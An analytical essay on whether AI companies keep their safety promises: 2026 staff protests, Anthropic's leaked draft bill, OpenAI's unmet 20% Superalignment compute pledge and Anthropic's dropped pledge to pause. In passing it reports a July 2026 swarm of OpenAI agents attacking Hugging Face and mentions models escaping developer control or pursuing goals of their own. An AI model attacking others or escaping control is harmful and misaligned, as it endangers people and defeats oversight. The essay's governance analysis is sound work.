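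This is a problem for Wiblin's argument, because employee pressure only helps safety if employees put safety ahead of their other interests. Google's protesters in 2018 asked their employer to give up revenue, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 were protecting their company, their leader and, in many cases, a large payment. They would probably have been much harder to organise if the board had kept Altman and asked them to delay a product.

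### The protests of 2026

By the summer of 2026, many more people at AI companies were publicly asking for the technology to slow down. More than 1,100 of them signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" at its launch. According to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, two co-founders of OpenAI, and Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

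A letter that a chief executive can sign alongside his employees puts little pressure on his company. The signatories asked the government for help, and none of them had to refuse work or threaten to resign. The letter didn't by itself require any company to do anything, but it may still have been useful because it showed people who had worried in private how many colleagues agreed with them.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 attracted far more attention. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A dozen employees of several AI companies described what followed in a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues. Many people discussed how to organise, and some urged senior executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Evan Hubinger, who had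 firmly defended Anthropic's safety policy in earlier arguments, wrote that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade.

Two days after Coxon's post, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers act together and "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who were thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed. Acting together addresses a weakness in most protests of this kind, because a manager can give one researcher's work to someone else and remember who refused it. The manager would find it much harder to deal with fifty researchers who had agreed in advance what they would do if the company broke a promise.

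An agreement like that would also be more convincing than another letter. Two people told the newspaper that colleagues joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed. Each new letter is a little easier to sign and probably worries executives a little less, unless people begin to act on the letters.

Altman responded to his staff in a meeting that week. Two people who attended told the newspaper he said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. This is a rare example of an assurance given first to employees, though it leaked within days. It committed OpenAI to little, because the company would not have to slow down if a rival refused.

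On Saturday, September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would have to help, since agreements between competitors can be illegal.
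3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compares Amodei's essay with Coxon's statements and finds almost the same account of the danger in both. But Amodei doesn't mention Coxon or promise that Anthropic will slow down unilaterally. The article describes embedded evaluators as a serious measure, because they let other people check what Anthropic is doing, but not as a slowdown. Employees had asked for a pause, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training.

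The timing suggests that Coxon influenced the essay, but the evidence is weak. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Both were public knowledge before Coxon resigned, and Amodei had already signed the open letter whose title he used. The attack also worried staff at several companies and helped persuade Coxon to leave, so it may have caused both the protests and the essay.

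Coxon's resignation may still have affected when the essay appeared and how firm it was. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a chief executive who stayed silent that week would have faced awkward questions from investors as well as staff. Amodei has not said when he started writing it.

The promise about evaluators was more specific than most. Infobae reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, could talk directly to employees, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei wrote in his second essay that the company had started working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. In this case, a promise led to a change in conduct within three months. The change made it easier for outsiders to check the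 company, and it may also help employees, who could raise a concern with someone who doesn't report to their manager.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Five weeks after Amodei called for more caution, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. The company had wanted federal rules for some time, but safety advocates were astonished by how hard the bill would make it for a government to stop a dangerous model.

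According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a company, and couldn't order it to stop directly. The department could do this only if a model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would assess the companies and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill would also override state rules on public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

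Wiblin adds that the government would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and that an order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. He isn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would count as imminent. He also finds a clause that seems meant to stop states from halting a model themselves, although a drafting error leaves it without effect. He suggests letting state attorneys general go to the same court, so that public safety wouldn't depend on the Commerce Secretary alone.

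Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called Anthropic's draft bill pretty reasonable and more than other leading AI companies had proposed. He thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House that summer, at giving auditors ongoing work and access to information, but weaker on emergency shutdowns and the power to write new rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, said the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won.

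The high bar has a less cynical explanation. In June the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most capable models, and the company had suspended them for nearly three weeks. Wiblin understands why Anthropic wouldn't want to give officials hostile to it more discretion, but he objects that it could have left the power with the states. Anthropic had defended the states' powers before. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company was lobbying Congress against a bill that would have stopped states regulating AI. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress* quotes the company's June 2026 statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The draft fits that statement only if its federal rules count as strong, which the critics denied.

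Anthropic responded within days, and Stanciuc (2026) reported on October 20, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the company would revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, gave the fullest explanation in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the company had written the draft because congressional offices wanted to see its ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. He promised clearer limits on how far the bill would override state law, but mostly offered more discussion on the burden of proof and the size of the danger.

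Mowshowitz accepted that a company circulating a bill doesn't ask for everything it wants. But he took this draft as a very bad sign, because it suggested that Anthropic was roughly content with a compromise he would now find unacceptable. He also thought that, because nobody could undo the danger, the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, instead of needing a court hearing beforehand. According to Wiblin, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better but attributed the problem to communication.

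On November 30 Amodei made a considerably stronger proposal. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he wanted the government to be able to block both releases and internal training if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Federal law would set only minimum requirements, and states could adopt stricter ones, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

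| | Draft leaked in October | Cimino's reply | Amodei's outline of November 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Still a court, but the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody uses the power | The government, through a well-defined administrative process |
| How great the danger must be | Imminent, with over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or severely injured | Probably time to reconsider the thresholds | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
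| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model | Federal law is a minimum, and states can go further in many areas |
| Speed of development | Leaves out the new ideas on pacing | Anthropic will explore policies in the coming months | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors |

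The outcry almost certainly caused the first concession. Anthropic had been circulating the text in private and changed its position within days of the leak, before anything else important had happened. But the company conceded little, and at that point it offered only another promise. Cimino's remark that states should be able to regulate a company's ability to shut down a model had some substance, because Anthropic had opposed one version of that idea only days earlier. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the company told Governor Gavin Newsom in an October 15 letter that it opposed requiring "kill switches" for whole models.

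The cause of the larger change in November is harder to identify because Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress in the November 3 election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats had largely resisted weakening state laws on AI. A company that wanted influence over the next Congress now had a good political reason to propose tougher rules and leave the states more power.

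Employees may have contributed to either change, but most of the visible pressure came from outside. Mowshowitz rushed out his first article partly so that Anthropic's staff could look into the bill and ask questions, and Wiblin urged staff to tell the company to stop pushing it. Neither appeal shows that many employees objected or that executives gave way because of employees. Wiblin also complains that Anthropic made it very hard for insiders to object by promoting the bill privately. Staff couldn't organise against it until they knew it existed, and many may have first learned of it from Politico.

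The second essay is an outline, so Anthropic could still support a weaker bill when Congress starts negotiating. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some lawmakers already consider the outline too weak, including Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that humans can't control. Anthropic's employees now have a public statement to compare with what its lobbyists support next. That is more than they had in October, but they will need to learn what the lobbyists are asking for while there is still time to object.

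## Two promises that came due: OpenAI's compute pledge and Anthropic's pledge to pause

A promise that a company published under its own name is harder to explain away than a leaked draft bill, which the company can always call provisional. In 2023, OpenAI promised a large share of its computing power to safety research, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI's promise came due within months. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to choose whether to pause, so its case shows more about how a company gets out of a promise than about whether it keeps one.

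### OpenAI's 20%

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, which would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's alignment research, would lead it. The company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years. Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

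The wording leaves the size of the pledge unclear. "Secured to date" limits it to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which may include chips it had ordered but not received. OpenAI also didn't say in the announcement whether the team would get a fifth of those chips for four years or a fixed amount of computing spread over four years.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of work a year in July 2023, and that its capacity then tripled every year.

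| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total capacity | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Team gets a fifth of the 2023 chips for four years | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) |
| Team gets 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) |

Under either reading, the promise is hardest to keep at the start and soon becomes easy. A growing company that was short of chips in 2023 but meant to keep the promise could have asked the team to wait a year or two. The promise was still a big one when OpenAI made it, because chips were scarce and any chip the team used was unavailable for ChatGPT's customers or for training the next model. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated OpenAI for The New Yorker in 2026, put the pledge's value at potentially more than $1 billion.

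### What the team got

In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20%. About half a dozen people who knew how the team worked told him that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including requests for the spare capacity that researchers could ask for between quarterly budgets. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, so it couldn't tell whether it was owed an equal share each year or most of the total at the end. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told Farrow and Marantz that the real figure was between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. The two reporters also wrote that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes parts of their story.

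Most of these sources are anonymous, and some probably left on bad terms. OpenAI hasn't published its records, which would settle the matter. But the accounts agree with each other and with what Leike said under his own name. He and Sutskever resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike didn't mention the 20%, but he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

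OpenAI broke up the team that week, ten months into a four-year project, and said it was moving its members to other research groups. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. That summer, five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. The company answered that it had promised at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and had always meant this to cover safety work across the company rather than a single team.

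This answer has some merit, because OpenAI did say in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it also said that the new effort was in addition to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe and preventing their misuse. If OpenAI now counts that existing work towards the 20%, the pledge is much easier to meet, and the company might already have been meeting it on the day of the announcement. OpenAI gave the senators no figures, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had kept either version of the pledge.

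Later teams with similar purposes didn't last long either. OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. A Mission Alignment team set up in September 2024 ended in February 2026, and its leader became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI kept other safety groups throughout, and companies reorganise for many reasons, so the end of a team doesn't prove that its work stopped. But a researcher would be unwise to rely on a team's name when deciding whether to take a job there.

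### Whether the pledge was for recruiting

The announcement was partly a job advertisement. It invited machine-learning researchers to apply, including people who had never worked on alignment, and linked to open positions. Promising scarce chips is a good way to attract these researchers, because they can't do much without them. A company that really wanted to solve the alignment problem would also have needed these researchers and offered them chips, so the offer isn't sinister in itself.

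Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the compute pledge had been effective at retaining staff. Few people were better placed to know, and his account is among the most direct evidence available on whether a safety promise kept people at an AI company. It doesn't show that Altman or anyone else made the promise for that purpose.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from being a non-profit has made many internal documents public. The best-known ones concern the company's founding, its structure and Altman's dismissal, and don't settle whom the compute pledge was for. The case also produced testimony about another promise, the non-profit structure. Twelve former employees said in a brief filed in April 2025 that OpenAI had used this structure to recruit and had often assured staff that it was essential to the mission. One of them, Todor Markov, made roughly the same argument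 as critics of safety theatre in a sworn declaration. He said he had come to see OpenAI's charter, which sets out its duties to humanity, as a smokescreen that attracted and kept idealistic people without restraining the company. Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, and he was describing his own conclusion, not an instruction he had seen.

If safety promises mainly placate staff, one would expect a company to promise a large amount of compute in vague terms, then refuse requests for it. The team's members describe this pattern. One would also expect the promises to stop placating the people who were refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in spring 2024, estimated that August that the number of its staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

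The pledge was a poor way to steer the company. Leike should have been able to win an argument about chips by pointing to a public number, but apparently he couldn't. Anthropic's policy at least required reports and had an officer responsible for compliance. OpenAI seems to have had nothing like that for the 20%. It had no agreed formula and published no accounts.

This case also fits, uncomfortably, the idea that staff pressure gives promises their force. Sutskever was the pledge's most powerful defender until he voted to remove Altman in November 2023. Nearly all employees then sided with Altman, which left Sutskever with little influence. A few dozen safety researchers could threaten to resign, but the other 700 employees weren't going to join them over a compute budget.

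### What Anthropic promised

In the first version of its RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote in large type, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. Scaling here means training more powerful models.

Within weeks, a reader pointed out that "and/or" could let the company delay a release while it continued training. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the policy had separate conditions for training and for release, each with its own trigger. He was right, but readers had to go through the policy's details to see this.

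Under the policy, the danger from other companies' models didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. Anthropic could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then in consultation with governments.

Version 2, from October 2024, made the exception much wider. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding only a little to the danger. An ordinary competitor could now trigger the exception, and in a race one probably would. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI, including its own models, had become, and put serious effort into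 persuading the American government to regulate.

Few people who described the policy as a promise to stop seem to have mentioned this footnote, and the main text gave them little reason to look for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. If staff couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, they had to treat it as having crossed. If the safeguards for that level weren't ready, Anthropic first had to find temporary measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level, so a pause was the last resort.

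Anthropic lists the main versions on a public page.

| Version | Date | Main changes | The pledge to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First policy | Pause or delay if safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Rewrites the thresholds and tests models less often | Kept, with a wider exception for rivals' conduct |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and splits the one for automating AI research in two | Kept |
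| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Kept, but with one condition easier to meet |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Separates the company's own plans from its advice to the industry | Removed |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies one threshold | States that the company is free to pause if it sees fit |

Anthropic made some early changes to its policy after breaching the policy's wording. Besides the late round of tests, its review of the first year found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which can make a model look weaker than it is. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance and "more flexibility" in the policy. Both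 conclusions may be right, but rules don't bind a company very tightly if it responds to missing one by seeking more flexibility.

As far as is publicly known, the pledge never led Anthropic to pause. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model was below the threshold for helping novices make weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 protections. Because these were ready, it didn't have to pause, which is how the policy was supposed to work.

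On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level researcher. It said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Reaching that threshold wouldn't have forced a pause either. Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it said it had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The threshold after that, a model that dramatically sped up AI progress, required the protection against government hackers that Karnofsky thought unachievable in time.

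### Why the pledge went

Version 3.0 removed the pledge and left the strict safeguards as advice to the industry. An appendix on competitors keeps a narrower promise to delay if the company's leaders think both that Anthropic is ahead of everyone else and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Critics called this part vague and weak. Karnofsky answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was meant to signal intentions and wouldn't do much good or much harm.

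Anthropic gave three official reasons for the change:

- Nobody could tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, and slower studies with real laboratory work gave ambiguous results, by which time a stronger model was out.
- Politics had turned against regulation, so governments weren't going to impose the same limits on everyone.
- One company couldn't meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

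The first reason explains less than it seems to, because the old policy already required Anthropic to assume the worst when results were ambiguous, and Anthropic says it did. The company had also hoped the thresholds would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, and it complains that uncertain results made a weak case for that. That is a good reason to be disappointed with the policy, but it doesn't clearly explain why Anthropic itself couldn't stop.

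The other two reasons are better, but neither was new. Karnofsky says the political disappointment was "not a very recent update". He also says he had thought from the start that a model could not be protected from governments if very powerful AI came soon, and had hoped people would figure something out. Yet version 2.2 said Anthropic believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". By February 2026 the thresholds were much closer. The timing fits the suspicion that a company wants to get out of a promise as it becomes harder to keep, but it also fits Karnofsky's explanation, since he had been pushing for the change for a year and wishes it had come sooner.

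Karnofsky also considered keeping the old text and using the exception for rivals when Anthropic needed it, which would have meant saying publicly that its own models were dangerous. Some people hoped such an announcement would alarm governments into acting. Karnofsky expected everyone to ignore it, and other companies to learn that such promises disappear as soon as they are inconvenient. He may be right about the reaction, but by rewriting the text, Anthropic gave up that public warning as well as the pause. Now, if it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain in a published risk report how its precautions compare with its rivals' and what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation.

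### What staff had said about it

Oliver Habryka complains mainly about a dozen or more conversations in which Anthropic employees told him the RSP was binding. He says the subject usually came up when he accused Anthropic of breaking its supposed promise to stay behind the frontier. The employees would reply that the frontier promise was vague at best, but that the RSP was explicit and he should hold the company to it.

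Nobody else has published records of these conversations, but part of the argument was in writing. In the autumn of 2023, Hubinger rebuked a critic who had complained that the RSP didn't make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause". Habryka then objected that the security measures were a checklist the company could complete whenever it liked. He compared them to OpenAI's new compute pledge, which was also costly but which nobody would call a commitment to pause.

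Hubinger agreed that Anthropic could always resume with enough time and effort, and that this made the commitment "relatively weak" as a pause. But he insisted that the security had to be in place before the company had the dangerous model. He thought there was a reasonable chance that this requirement would force a pause, and suggested that somebody start a prediction market, where people bet on whether something will happen. Habryka started one, and at one point the market's probability of a pause lasting at least a month was 35%.

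When Habryka raised the exchange again in 2026, in the comments on Karnofsky's essay, Hubinger said it was unrelated to the new complaint because the critic hadn't asked whether the company might move its lines. He added that he had always said such policies depended on becoming law. He now thought that was extremely unlikely, so he agreed that people should expect less from them.

Habryka replied by imagining a user of his website who worries that it will pass on her private messages. He tells her that she can't have read the privacy policy, which plainly commits him never to do so. A week later he uses a clause that lets him change the policy, and sends her messages to strangers. He could say that he had only described the policy as it stood then, but she would be right to feel cheated. Habryka also noted that the betting market he and Hubinger had set up made no exception for Anthropic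 rewriting its policy.

Hubinger's reading of his own words is literally accurate, and his concession in 2023 counts in his favour, because someone trying to oversell the policy wouldn't have made it. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause. If the honest answer included "unless we change the policy first", it was misleading to leave that out while scolding the critic for not reading. Hubinger may well have misled himself too, and not expected the company to drop the whole idea.

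In *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay, Karnofsky presented these policies as a way to build broad agreement that AI companies should pause under certain conditions, which could then lead to regulation. His paper the following year suggested wording that would let a company out of its commitment if a less careful rival was close to overtaking it. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent and says his objection is to what other people at Anthropic told him. Karnofsky isn't a neutral judge of the company, though. He disclosed in the 2023 essay that he is married to its president and has a financial interest in it through her.

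### Who relied on the promise

Karnofsky argues in Anthropic's defence that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and said specifically that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He guesses there is some truth in the complaints, but he has seen few details of who promised what to whom, and who made important decisions because of it. Mostly he has seen people quote Hubinger. He can't recall coming across such a promise himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

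The first half of this is true but does little to help the company. Anthropic itself wrote the words "public commitment", and Williams and Freund, who largely support the new version, say without qualification that the old one contained a commitment to pause. This is enough to show that the company made the promise, without a recording of a private conversation.

His argument about reliance is stronger. One of his critics wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge, but named nobody. The best evidence from inside is still Drake Thomas's remark that the RSP had played some role in recruiting, but less than unwritten assurances had. An employee who took a job because of the pledge, and is still there, has obvious reasons not to say so, since she would be publicly admitting that her employer had misled her or that she had misread a footnote. But employees would also be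 silent if hardly any of them had relied on the pledge.

Habryka gives a more specific example from outside the company. He says that people in AI safety and effective altruism would tell him it was vital for America to beat China to powerful AI. When he answered that China could steal the models, they would say it couldn't, because Anthropic had committed to security good enough to prevent that. He thinks some of them would have chosen different strategies if they had known such security wasn't achievable. Another participant, who had spent a lot of time with people working on security for AI models, had never heard any of them cite Anthropic's policy as a reason for that work. Habryka replied that he meant people without a security background. That is plausible, since experts had less need to take the company's word for it.

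Habryka also claims that if-then commitments drew about 60% of the AI safety movement's talent and funding away from asking governments to slow AI down directly. Karnofsky disagrees, because testing models for dangerous abilities was popular before anyone proposed these commitments and is useful without them. Someone from METR said that only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. During the argument, Habryka withdrew his claim that the policy had driven most safety work at Anthropic and put the share at perhaps 15% to 20%. His 60% figure is a similar guess, so it isn't strong evidence. But one person who had disagreed with him in 2023 now said that Habryka's view of these policies had held up better than his own.

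### A promise its maker can amend

Normally only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If a man promises to repay a loan but keeps the right to cancel the debt whenever he likes, he has done little more than tell the lender his plans. By that standard the RSP was never much of a commitment, because Anthropic's board could change it and neither the public nor the staff had a vote.

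Karnofsky objects that "we can revise anytime" poorly describes what happened, because he started pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and it took a year of hard work. He would like future changes to be somewhat easier, though not effortless. A rule that takes a year to remove can restrain a company for that year, but the delay came from the company's internal process, and outsiders could not predict how long it would last or extend it.

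Some critics think he misunderstands what a commitment is for. One of them compared the RSP to nuclear deterrence. Once the missiles have been launched, retaliating does no good, so the threat works only if everyone believes a country will retaliate anyway. Similarly, a company that would certainly stop might have persuaded its rivals not to race, even if stopping looked foolish once the race was on. An Anthropic employee in the discussion disagreed, and doubted that any leading company would pause because of a policy like this unless it already thought pausing was a good idea.

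Karnofsky doesn't believe the threat would have deterred anyone. He says some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity. That seems likely, and it is a serious problem for the comparison, because a threat only deters those who would be worse off if it were carried out, and a pause at Anthropic would have made its rivals better off.

Dropping the promise openly counts somewhat against the charge of theatre, at least as a charge about motives. A company that only wanted to reassure people could more easily have kept the pledge and defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to reach, an option Anthropic itself mentions. OpenAI did something close to this when it told the senators that the 20% had always covered the whole company. Anthropic announced the change, explained it and let a senior employee argue with angry critics, one of whom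 called this far more virtuous than lying.

But Anthropic's frankness in dropping the pledge in 2026 is little evidence of what the pledge did in the two and a half years before. During that time, the company could point to it when dealing with recruits, legislators and people who might otherwise have campaigned against it, even while working on a replacement. When Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the policy, in March and May 2025, Karnofsky was already trying to get rid of the pledge to pause, and staff had been able to read early discussion of something like the new policy since January. Version 2.2 still opened with the public commitment. The leaders may not have decided by then, and a company can't announce every change it is considering. Still, an engineer who accepted a job at Anthropic in the summer of 2025 because of that commitment would have found, once she could read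 the internal documents, that the person working full-time on the policy wanted to remove it.

Her colleagues don't seem to have rebelled. Karnofsky describes a common reaction to version 3.0 as sad acceptance that the change was necessary. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team, had resigned two weeks earlier and written about how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions, but he didn't blame the RSP. There was no group of public resignations like the one at OpenAI in 2024. Staff who had expected a pause may have come to accept the change during a year of discussion, or may have stopped expecting a pause long before.

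The angriest responses came from outsiders like Habryka, who had argued with employees about the pledge and saw the final text when everyone else did. At OpenAI, researchers also learned about the broken promise first, each time a manager refused them chips, while the public kept believing the 20% pledge for most of a year. If safety promises do falsely reassure people, they probably work best on those who haven't yet joined the company.

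## Whether the promises restrain companies now

Someone deciding whether to join an AI company can look up how outsiders have scored its promises, even though she can't read its internal documents. One detailed scoring covers eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 and nine more companies made later. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on risks.

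*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions, 30 for each company. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, Anthropic second with 80%, and Apple last with 13.3%.

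Some of the points were easy to get. Every company got a point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made sound and images, but half of the companies don't make models that produce either. The lowest was for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies average 17%.) A company might protect its weights well but have good reason to say little about how.

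To check whether companies had kept their promise to empower their trust and safety teams, Wang and colleagues looked for a named team with documented resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and the start-up Inflection got a point on this question. Anthropic and OpenAI, the top scorer overall, did not. OpenAI had broken up its Superalignment team earlier that year.

Wang and colleagues can't tell whether any company did these things because it had promised to. Anthropic, for example, would probably have tested its models even without a White House commitment. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they changed because of it.

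### What the grades measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the wording of twelve companies' frameworks. The researchers, from SaferAI, used 65 criteria based on how industries like aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion and gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most. "We will" scored higher than "we may consider". Overall, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

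The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to practise. But some of the gaps are hard to excuse. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it was willing to accept. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a job in detail. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy before the company removed its pledge to pause, so the rewritten policy might not keep the narrow lead. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42.

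The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including research, governance and harms that have already happened. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which concerns preparations for AI that humans might not be able to control. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers set the grades, mostly from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause.

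The institute has campaigned for years for drastic action on AI, and several of its reviewers share its fears, so they may grade more harshly than others would. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their weights and let customers add their own controls. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He also said their growing willingness to answer it "shows that they care", though it is better evidence that they care about their grades than about safety.

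| | White House commitments (public evidence to the end of 2024) | Wording of the safety framework | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Not among the signatories | 16% | F |

A company putting on safety theatre could do well on all three by publishing a lot, writing its policy in firm language and answering the survey. Stelling and colleagues admit that they can't see whether companies follow their frameworks, and that scoring frameworks may encourage companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual published report on its tests, although its framework had promised to share the results. A low grade is probably better evidence than a high one, because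 publishing a policy takes little effort and some companies still haven't done it.

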